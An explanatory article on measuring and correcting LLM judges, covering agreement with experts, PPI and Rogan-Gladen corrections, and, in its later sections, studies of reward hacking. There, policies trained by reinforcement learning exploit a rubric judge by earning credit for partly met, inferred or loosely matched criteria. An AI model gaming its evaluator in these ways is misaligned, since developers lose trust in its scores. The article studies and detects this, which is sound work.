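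- **Invented terms.** The answer used medical terms that don't exist, including mixtures of Polish with English or Latin.
- **Misused terms.** The terms exist but mean something else.
- **Misspelled terms.** The spelling or notation was wrong.

Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judge relied more on surface overlap with the official answer, while experts paid attention to clinical and linguistic errors. That fits the first pattern well, because the judge may overlook a mistake in the next sentence if the expected words are present. But the judge isn't necessarily at fault in all six. Without answer options, a question may have more than one good answer, and an expert and a judge can reasonably differ about how much detail it requires. In those cases, the developer should fix the question or the rubric before changing the judge.

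### The human ceiling

A kappa of 0.52 would be poor for checking arithmetic but might be respectable for a question on which physicians often disagree. Researchers therefore compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other, which is called the human ceiling.

A good judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, so it is misleading to call the agreement rate between experts a ceiling. Suppose physicians are right on 90% of yes/no questions and make their mistakes independently. Two physicians will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.90² + 0.10² = 82% of the time. A judge that is always right would agree with either of them 90% of the time.

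Comparing judge-to-majority agreement with physician-to-physician agreement favours the judge. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three physicians is right 97.2% of the time, so a judge that is right only 85% of the time would agree with that majority on 83% of questions. Two physicians would agree with each other on 82%, even though each is more accurate than the judge.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, used a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians independently checked one model's answers to 159 cases based on real laboratory reports, making 1,296 yes/no decisions each. The researchers compared the automated grader with the majority of the three, and each physician with the other two, using a fourth physician to break ties. In both comparisons, the reference came from other people and had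 a way to resolve disagreement, though the reference labels weren't identical.

The grader had a balanced F1 of 0.930, compared with an average of 0.904 for the physicians. Its kappa was 0.861 and theirs was 0.810. The results for each stage of clinical reasoning are less uniform:

| Stage | Decisions | Grader's balanced F1 | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 174 | 0.912 | 0.873 |
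| Calculation | 120 | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Matching evidence to the case | 318 | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Applying evidence | 153 | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Recommendation | 234 | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Detecting critical errors | 297 | 0.906 | 0.930 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the grader's overall agreement as similar to that of individual physicians, though they didn't formally test the difference. They say its higher scores at the two evidence stages don't indicate an advantage. Physicians agreed least about applying evidence, so the reference labels for that stage are uncertain. Few answers met the criteria for matching evidence, so the estimate for that stage rests on few positive cases. All the answers came from a single model, and Zhao and colleagues point out that agreement with physicians can't rule out biases that the grader shares with the models it grades.

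The grader made six mistakes in 297 decisions on critical errors, while the average physician made between four and five, so its lower score there is also not strong evidence against it. But a missed error could do the most harm at this stage, so a larger sample is needed before anyone relies on the grader for safety checks.

ClinConsensus also reports a judge that agreed with physicians more than they agreed with each other. The two groups of physicians had an average balanced F1 of 0.772 with each other. The strict GPT-5.1 judge averaged 0.759 against the two groups, and the Qwen judge trained on physicians' labels averaged 0.826. Training on many physicians' labels probably taught the Qwen judge their usual standard and smoothed out individual habits. This makes it a good predictor of what physicians will say, but if they share a mistaken belief, it may have learned that too.

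The Polish study shows how the choice of human raters can raise the agreement between them, which is treated as the ceiling for the judge. Its experts had a kappa of 0.921 with each other on control questions, far above the judge's 0.649. However, each expert answered only 15 of these questions, and the researchers removed one expert as an outlier before calculating the figure. Dropping an unreliable rater can be justified, but it makes the remaining raters look more consistent, so the developer should report the result with and without that rater.

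Williams and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of agreement statistics. When a judge disagrees with clinicians, it may be mistaken or it may be closer to the right answer, and researchers can't determine which without an independent standard of correctness.

### Can the judge take one expert's place?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal way to decide whether a judge could replace one of the human raters it is compared with. The test needs at least three people who have rated the same outputs.

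Suppose physicians A, B and C have each marked the same 100 outputs pass or fail. The developer uses B and C as the reference and checks, for each output, whether the judge or A agrees with more of them. When B and C disagree, the result is always a tie, because any verdict matches exactly one of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 outputs, the judge does better on 6, physician A does better on 12, and they tie on 82. Ties count for both sides, so the judge is at least as good as physician A on 88 outputs and physician A is at least as good as the judge on 94, a gap of six points in the physician's favour.

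Calderon and colleagues allow the judge to be slightly worse because it is much cheaper. They suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the human raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers, whose labels cost less. A significance test checks whether the true gap is smaller than the allowance. With these 100 outputs, the gap could plausibly be as large as 13 points (0.13), so the judge passes with an allowance of 0.2 and fails with 0.1. The developer repeats the procedure with each physician set aside in turn, adjusts for having run several tests, and accepts the judge if it passes for at least half of the physicians.

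The test is fairer than comparing a judge with a majority that includes the physician it might replace. It also accounts for sampling error, which a simple comparison of two kappas often leaves out. But the result depends heavily on the allowance, and an allowance of 0.2 is generous for a task such as spotting dangerous prescriptions. Frequent ties also make the test easier to pass. If the two remaining physicians disagreed on every output, even a coin toss would tie every time and pass.

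Passing the test doesn't justify replacing the whole panel either. If the judge replaces one of three physicians and the panel decides by majority, its verdict affects the label only when the other two disagree. If it replaces all three, every error it makes becomes an error in the label.

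## How can a small expert sample correct a large automated score?

The judge in the worked example has passed 70% of 10,000 outputs, and experts would accept 60% of them. Suppose experts label 500 outputs drawn at random, and the sample happens to match the full set exactly:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Experts reject | 80 | 120 | 200 |
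| Total | 350 | 150 | 500 |

A developer could ignore the judge and report the experts' figure, 300 out of 500, with a standard error of 0.022. Several methods instead combine the 500 expert labels with the judge's scores on 9,500 outputs that no expert has read. They all give 60% on this table, but they differ in precision and in how badly they fail when the labels come from another model or an earlier month.

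### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Medical screening has the same problem, since a test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula that estimates the true share of sick people from the share who test positive. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to LLM judges.

The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the judge's pass rate, sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate). Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

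pass rate = J × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

The sample has the same error rates as the full set, so the corrected rate is

(0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

When J is 0.50, a real improvement of ten points appears as five. Dividing by J reverses this shrinkage, but it also magnifies errors, so an error of one point in the pass rate becomes two points in the corrected rate. If J were 0, the pass rate would be the same whatever the true rate, so no correction could recover the true rate.

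For scores with several levels, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table that shows, for each correct score, how often the judge gives each possible score. They simulated 1,000 conference papers with six possible review scores, a judge that favoured the middle of the scale, and 200 labelled papers. On average over ten runs, the judge put 312 papers in the "weak accept" category, where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced this to 265. For "weak reject", however, the correction turned an excess of 22 papers into a shortfall of 20. A table for six levels contains 30 error rates, which are hard to estimate precisely from 200 labels.

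### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is the method that Fisch and colleagues combined with stratified sampling. It doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the labelled ones. With a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, the expert's verdict is one higher than the judge's on 30 outputs and one lower on 80:

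average difference = (30 − 80) / 500 = −0.10

corrected rate = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

This works because a random sample has, on average, the same expert-minus-judge difference as the full set, so adding that difference to the judge's average score cancels the judge's bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the program that makes the predictions, so a bad judge makes the interval wider but not invalid. Its examples came from fields such as genomics, astronomy and ecology, where labels are also expensive.

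It can make the interval wider than if the developer had ignored the judge, though. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

The part in brackets measures how unrepresentative the labelled sample is. If the sample contains too many outputs that the judge passed, the bracket is negative and the estimate comes down. A λ of 0 removes the judge's verdicts from the estimate, and a λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The developer estimates the best λ from the labels by dividing the covariance of the expert and judge verdicts by the variance of the judge's verdicts. For a pass/fail judge, that ratio is the experts' acceptance rate for passed outputs minus their acceptance rate for failed ones, here 0.771 − 0.20 = 0.571. It would be 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect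 one.

### Why the standard errors differ

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimate has the same form, with λ = 1/J, which is 2 in the worked example. All the methods can therefore go in one table. The last column shows how many labels experts alone would need for the same precision.

| Method | λ | Standard error | Equivalent expert-only labels |
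|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0 | 0.022 | 500 |
| PPI++ | 0.54 | 0.019 | about 690 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.021 | about 540 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2 | 0.036 | about 190 |

Experts alone have the standard error of any simple random sample of this size. For PPI and Rogan-Gladen, the calculations are:

PPI: √(0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + 0.21 / 500) = 0.021

Rogan-Gladen: √(0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + 0.40² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.60² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 300) / 0.50 = 0.036

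In the PPI line, 0.21 is the variance of the expert-minus-judge difference. The Rogan-Gladen line adds up the errors in the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity, then divides by J. For PPI++, the squared correlation between expert and judge verdicts, ρ², is 0.286. Using the judge's verdicts removes that share of the experts' variance, so the standard error is √(0.24 × (1 − 0.286) / 500) = 0.0185. Allowing for error in the judge's pass rate raises this to 0.0187 and lowers the best λ from 0.57 to 0.54.

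The order comes from how much each method adjusts for an unlucky draw. Suppose the judge passed 72% of the labelled outputs instead of 70%. Experts would typically accept about 61.1% of this sample, which would be the estimate from expert labels alone. PPI++ subtracts 0.57 × 2 = 1.1 points, giving 60.0%. PPI subtracts the full two points, giving 59.1%, a slight overcorrection. Rogan-Gladen subtracts four points, giving 57.1%.

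Rogan-Gladen always overcorrects more than PPI when both use the same random sample. The best λ is a difference between two rates, so it is at most 1, while 1/J is at least 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that PPI also has a strictly smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. It also proposes an estimator that, for pass/fail verdicts, is equivalent to PPI++ with the best λ.

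PPI is only slightly more precise than experts alone here, and a slightly worse judge would make it less precise. If sensitivity were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the standard error would be 0.024 for PPI and 0.020 for PPI++. PPI++ is the better default for a developer with a fresh random sample. With a pass/fail judge, PPI++ amounts to stratifying by verdict after drawing the sample, so it is about as precise as the proportional stratified sample.

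### Intervals that include the judge's errors

The judge's 70% comes from 10,000 outputs, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval around it runs from 69.1% to 70.9%. The true 60% is far outside that interval. Scoring a million outputs would narrow the interval but leave it centered around 70%.

Lee and colleagues instead build an interval around the Rogan-Gladen estimate that accounts for uncertainty in the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. They also add one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate, which keeps small samples from producing extreme values. In the worked example, the interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

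Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations of a judge with a specificity of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.90, using 1,000 scored outputs and 200 labels. Across 21 true rates from 0 to 100%, the raw interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every rate. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and calibrating it on a tenth of the votes. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they couldn't reliably separate models with similar win rates.

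The width depends partly on which outputs the experts label, since sensitivity comes from acceptable outputs and specificity from unacceptable ones. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten outputs of each kind, followed by this division of the budget:

unacceptable / acceptable ≈ (1 / pass rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

In simulation, the rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split. In the worked example, it gives a sample of 231 unacceptable outputs and 269 acceptable ones, which lowers the standard error only from 0.0358 to 0.0351. An equal split does slightly better, at 0.0349, because the rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. The rule is also hard to apply to new outputs, because nobody knows whether an output is acceptable until an expert has read it. It suits a developer who already has labelled outputs for a new judge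 to rescore.

### Setting the number of expert labels in advance

Kim's two-stage design, in which the judge scores everything and experts score a planned subsample, includes a formula for the size of that subsample. The developer first works out how many ratings the study would need if experts did all the work; call this n*. A pilot then gives an estimate of ρ², the squared correlation between judge and expert ratings. If the judge scores N outputs, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give

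expert labels needed = N × (1 − ρ²) / (N / n* − ρ²)

In one of Kim's examples, where ρ² is 0.70, 65 expert ratings combined with 2,000 judge scores match the precision of 200 expert ratings alone (n* = 200). The judge in the worked example is much less useful, with a ρ² of 0.286, so matching the precision of 500 expert labels takes 10,000 × 0.714 / (20 − 0.286), or about 363 expert labels.

Adding judge scores reduces the number of expert labels needed, but never below n* × (1 − ρ²). In the worked example that floor is 357, so scoring a million outputs instead of 10,000 would save about six labels. The benefit also depends on ρ². If n* is 100, doubling the judge's scores from 200 to 400 reduces the expert labels needed from 95 to 92 when ρ² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 when ρ² is 0.8.

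Kim's estimator predicts the expert rating for every output, then corrects the average using the prediction errors on the rated outputs, weighted according to each output's chance of selection. If the prediction is the judge's score, this is PPI with weights. The developer sets the selection chances and so knows them, which keeps the estimate valid even if the predictions are poor. The judge doesn't have to agree closely with experts to be worth using, since even a modest ρ² saves some labels, and the formula gives the number saved.

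The design's weak point is its reliance on a pilot to estimate ρ². If the developer's pilot suggests a ρ² of 0.70 when the true value is 0.286, the formula would give 155 labels, and the study would be only as precise as one with about 216 expert labels, not the intended 500. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low ρ² or checking a range of values. The design also treats the expert ratings as correct, so it does not protect against inconsistent experts.

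### At best, half the labels

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that for pass/fail verdicts, no unbiased method can increase the effective number of expert labels by more than a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), and that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest possible variance. In the worked example, the factor is 1.4.

They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores. The factor is then at most 2, so even an unlimited number of judge scores can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. This seriously restricts developers of the strongest models, who often have no better model to use as a judge.

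The theorem assumes that the judge and the experts both give pass/fail verdicts and that the experts label outputs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the method uses only the verdicts and doesn't model how they depend on the prompt. "No more accurate" means that the judge's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are acceptable. This comparison is natural on true/false questions, where the judge's agreement rate equals its accuracy on the questions. On other tasks, it assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

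A judge that meets this condition makes at least as many mistakes as one that passes everything, but it can still be informative, depending on which outputs it gets wrong. Suppose 99% of outputs are acceptable, and the judge fails every bad output along with an equal number of good ones. Its agreement is 99%, and the factor is 1.98, almost the maximum.

The limit doesn't apply to the judge in the worked example, because the judge agrees with the experts on 78% of outputs and only 60% of outputs are acceptable. Using the judge still saves less than half the labels. If the model improved until 90% of its outputs were acceptable and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the limit would apply and the factor would fall to 1.2.

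Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real judges on two benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench compares chatbot answers, with GPT-4 standing in for the experts. The factor stayed below 2 except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

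A judge that is better than the model can exceed the limit. Under a more general version of the result, which covers PPI, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can increase the effective number of labels by up to a factor of 4. This may be realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as when the judge compares a medical answer with a physician-written rubric. The theorem also doesn't cover stratified sampling, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests at the frontier, adding PPI to a stratified sample rarely improved on the stratified sample alone by more than a factor of 2.

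The same threshold applies to Rogan-Gladen on a fresh random sample. With a very large number of judge scores, it beats experts alone only if ρ² is above 0.5. When half the outputs are acceptable and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found that none met the threshold, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Newer judges may meet it more often, but a developer who already has the sample can use PPI++ without depending on the judge to do so.

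### Reusing a calibration for another model

Rogan-Gladen's advantage appears when the developer has no new labels. Suppose a second model's outputs are 70% acceptable, the judge passes 75% of them, and the only labels are the 500 from the first model. The methods then report:

| Method | Reported rate (truth: 70%) |
|---|---|
| Old expert labels alone | 60% |
| PPI++ | 63% |
| PPI | 65% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70% |

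When experts label one model's outputs and the judge scores another's, Rogan-Gladen works better than PPI or PPI++. PPI and PPI++ assume that the labelled outputs are typical of the ones being scored, which isn't true here. Rogan-Gladen assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true pass rate of the scored outputs at 50% and varied that of the calibration set from 25% to 75%, and only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

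This makes it tempting to calibrate a judge once and use the result for every new model. Fiedler, who works at the job-search company Indeed, studied what happens if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.50 for the second model instead of 0.60. The judge would then pass 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 78% of its outputs, three points more than before. With the first model's calibration, the corrected rate would be (0.78 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 76%, which is six points too high. In general, the error is

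(true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity) / J

where each difference is the new model's value minus the old one's, and J comes from the old calibration. If the old J were 0.20, the same mismatch of three points would produce an error of 15. PPI++ has no way round this. Fiedler shows that any method that shares a calibration between models and still recovers the true difference must use λ = 1/J.

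A high agreement rate doesn't rule out such differences. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with experts 78% of the time could be biased by up to 22 points in either direction, depending on the model. Without further information, its raw scores could put two models in the wrong order unless their true rates differed by more than 44 points.

Fiedler's most striking case uses biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. An LLM judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the reference labels. Fiedler calibrated the judge on a third of the questions and used the other two thirds as the test set, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's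 lead were:

| Method | Labels used for calibration | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | none | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | both models | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | both models | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse, and its interval excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Qwen's calibration didn't allow for the judge failing so many correct answers, so the correction counted them as real errors and then magnified the mistake by dividing by a J of 0.38. Fiedler's formula predicts that this would make Gemma's estimated accuracy 46 points too low. The actual error was 52 points.

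Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty but left Rogan-Gladen's interval too wide to use. The judge's J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval in the table excludes the true value of 4.8. Fiedler split the questions into calibration and test sets only once, so chance may explain some of the overshoot. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

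The difference in the judge's J between the two models, −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), was an early sign of the problem. Fiedler recommends measuring this difference before sharing any calibration, and reporting it along with each model's sensitivity, specificity and J. But an interval that includes zero doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. On the maths questions, the interval included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6). PPI++, with the same total number of labels divided between both models, estimated a gap of 0.9 points, and its interval included the true gap.

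A comparison of raw scores can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores put the two models at 72% and 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The estimated gap was almost exactly right because both scores were too high by 39 points.

Checking whether models can share a calibration requires expert labels on outputs from every model, which cancels much of the initial saving in labels. Sharing saves more labeling later if the error rates prove stable and the developer keeps comparing the same models with the same judge. For a close comparison, or a model from a new family, collecting separate labels and using PPI++ seems safer.

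### Carrying a judge's confidence to another subject

Developers also often adjust the confidence levels a judge reports, using a small formula fitted to labelled examples. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, an audit from September 2026, tested whether a formula fitted on one subject works on another. It covered 1,176 such transfers across 13 judges, two models that wrote the answers, and eight kinds of task, such as maths, coding and summarising.

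Some developers use the change in the answering model's accuracy between tasks as a warning that the old formula will fail. In the audit's main set of 448 transfers, the correlation between this change and the effect of recalibration was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from the other model, it was 0.09. The change in accuracy can mislead because accuracy may stay the same while the meaning of the scores changes. For example, a judge might give half the answers a confidence of 25% and the other half 75%. On one task, these confidences match the share of answers that are correct. On another, 75% of the low-scored answers are correct and 25% of the high-scored ones. Half the answers are correct on both tasks, and the distribution of scores is identical.

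Labels from the new task worked better. The audit compared two common formulas: temperature scaling, which fits one number, and Platt scaling, which fits two. The table gives the share of transfers in which recalibration made the confidence levels less accurate.

| Formula | Fitted on the old task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

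The audit's summary compares the 9% with the 34%, which overstates the value of new labels because part of that gap comes from the choice of formula. With temperature scaling, 16 new labels reduced the harm only from 13% to 9%. New labels mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one leading commercial judge in the audit. Its confidence was better to begin with, and Platt scaling from another task made it worse on average, but Platt scaling on 16 new labels improved it.

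These results concern the confidence attached to single verdicts, so they don't directly test a corrected pass rate. The labels also came from answer keys, unit tests and text overlap, with a small language model deciding borderline cases, and each task had only 40 questions. But the audit also includes a proof, independent of its data, that no method can guarantee accurate confidence levels without labels from the new task or some assumption about it. For example, if a judge gives every answer the same score, the scores look the same whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct.

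### When the old correction makes things worse

A calibration can go out of date even if the developer keeps the same judge and the same task. Suppose the model in the worked example goes through more training, in which it learns to exploit the judge. Experts would still accept 60% of its outputs, and the judge's sensitivity is still 0.90, but its specificity has fallen from 0.60 to 0.30. The judge now passes

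0.90 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.82

or 82% of the outputs. The developer applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates:

(0.82 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

The corrected score has risen from 60% to 84% although the outputs have not improved, and it is further from the truth than the raw 82%. Lee and colleagues' interval would run from about 78% to 90%, because it accounts for sampling error in the old labels but not for a change in the judge's error rates. With the old labels, PPI would give 72% and PPI++ 67%. These estimates are less wrong only because they stay closer to the old expert average, which happens to still be correct. If quality had risen, they would have missed most of the rise.

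The judge's scores can't show which of these has happened. If the model had truly improved to 84% and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, the judge would have passed 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.16 = 82% of the outputs, the same as it does now.

Fresh expert labels can distinguish the two cases. With the new specificity, J is 0.20 and the correction gives (0.82 + 0.30 − 1) / 0.20 = 60% again. But dividing by 0.20 also magnifies sampling error. With 500 new labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would have a standard error of 0.085 and a 95% interval more than 30 points wide. PPI++ would have a standard error of 0.021, compared with 0.022 for the expert labels alone, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts would now add almost no precision.

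## How do models learn to exploit a judge?

In the last example, the judge's specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.30 during training, although the judge did not change. This is possible because specificity is an average over the unacceptable outputs the judge receives, and training changes which outputs those are.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and a training program adjusts the policy so that the higher-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the program's only information about quality, so a bad answer that the judge passes gets the same reinforcement as a good one.

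Suppose the 4,000 unacceptable outputs in the worked example include 400 of a kind that the judge always passes, such as confident answers with an invented statistic. The judge passes a third of the other 3,600, which makes 400 + 1,200 = 1,600 mistaken passes, as before. Suppose also that training is as simple as possible. In each round, the developer discards every output that the judge fails, and the policy learns to produce each kind of output in the same proportion as it appears among those that remain.

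| Training round | Judge's pass rate | Truly acceptable | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 80.9% | 77.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 90.3% | 89.9% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 91.6% | 83.9% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 93.5% | 64.6% | 1.00 |
| 30 | 96.1% | 38.9% | 1.00 |

At first, training mostly removes ordinary bad outputs, so quality rises. But the judge passes 90% of acceptable outputs and all outputs with invented statistics, so each round makes the latter about 11% more common relative to good answers. After round 4, these outputs start to displace good answers. The pass rate keeps rising, so it doesn't show that quality has peaked. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using error rates from before training, would put the acceptable share after round 20 at an impossible 107%.

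Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early measurement of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model instead of people to label comparisons, then trained other reward models on those comparisons. When they optimised a policy against one of these models, its score from the gold model first rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

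### Passing what a stronger panel rejects

Four studies from 2026 look at the same process with LLM judges. All four use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, then makes above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an LLM judge marked as met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

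The reference was a panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They calculated

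exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly passed criteria)

If the judge newly passes 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

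By the end of the weak-judge medical run, the panel judged about two-thirds of the policy's newly gained credit to be undeserved. The formula is conservative, because it counts credit for a criterion as undeserved only if all three panel models reject it. The rise in this rate is better evidence of exploitation than its starting level, since a weak judge makes many mistakes on any new output. The rate can also rise because real improvements have run out while mistaken credits continue. That seems to be part of what happened here, as the panel's score levelled off while the training judge's score kept rising.

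A separate test, with GPT-4.1 grading 1,000 HealthBench conversations, showed the same difference between the medical policies. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that score.

Because the reference is a panel of models, Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against pass/fail labels from medical and science experts, with about 3,200 labels in each subject. The panel models had a balanced F1 of 0.79 to 0.81, within the range reported for agreement between human graders. However, the experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models under different rubrics. No expert checked the outputs of the trained policies, so a mistake that the panel shares with the training judge would go unnoticed.

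The same check shows that testing a judge on ordinary outputs can reveal little about how it will perform during training. The weak judge's balanced F1 was 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, only three to seven points below the panel models. Yet during training it gave about seven times as many mistaken credits as the strong judge.

### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 mistaken credits from the four main runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types.

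In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge passed an answer that met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require an answer to name a drug and warn against taking it with alcohol, and the judge might pass an answer that only names the drug. In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state. An answer that recommends seeing a doctor "soon" might get credit for saying that the symptoms are urgent. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, where the answer covered the right topic but made a different claim from the one the criterion required.

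These proportions hardly changed during training or between the weak and strong judges. The policy got more credit from the same kinds of error rather than finding new ones. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics in general. That is plausible, although models both explained and sorted the errors, which may account for some of the uniformity.

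### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three strong models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no outside judge. It compares what the policy writes after seeing the rubric with what it would write without the rubric.

The policy first sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. A program then calculates how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it. The measure uses the average log-probability per token, a token being a word or part of a word:

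gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

For example, if the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. As the policy learns to cover the rubric's points unprompted, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy starts learning tricks that raise the judge's score without satisfying the rubric, the gap should stop closing.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. Under the weak judge, a developer who kept the version with the best judge score would therefore have kept one trained past the version the panel scored highest. The loss was modest, though. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, choosing by the judge's score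 gave a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, compared with at most 0.13% below when choosing by the gap.

The measure depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric. It did so in these tests, where the panel gave the medical answers an average score of 0.81. But the measure only tracks whether the policy is getting closer to the rubric, so it can't reveal a problem with the rubric itself.

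### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues found such a problem even in the runs with the strong judge. They had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's medical answers with those of the original model, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

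The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. It also made answers 2.8 times as long.

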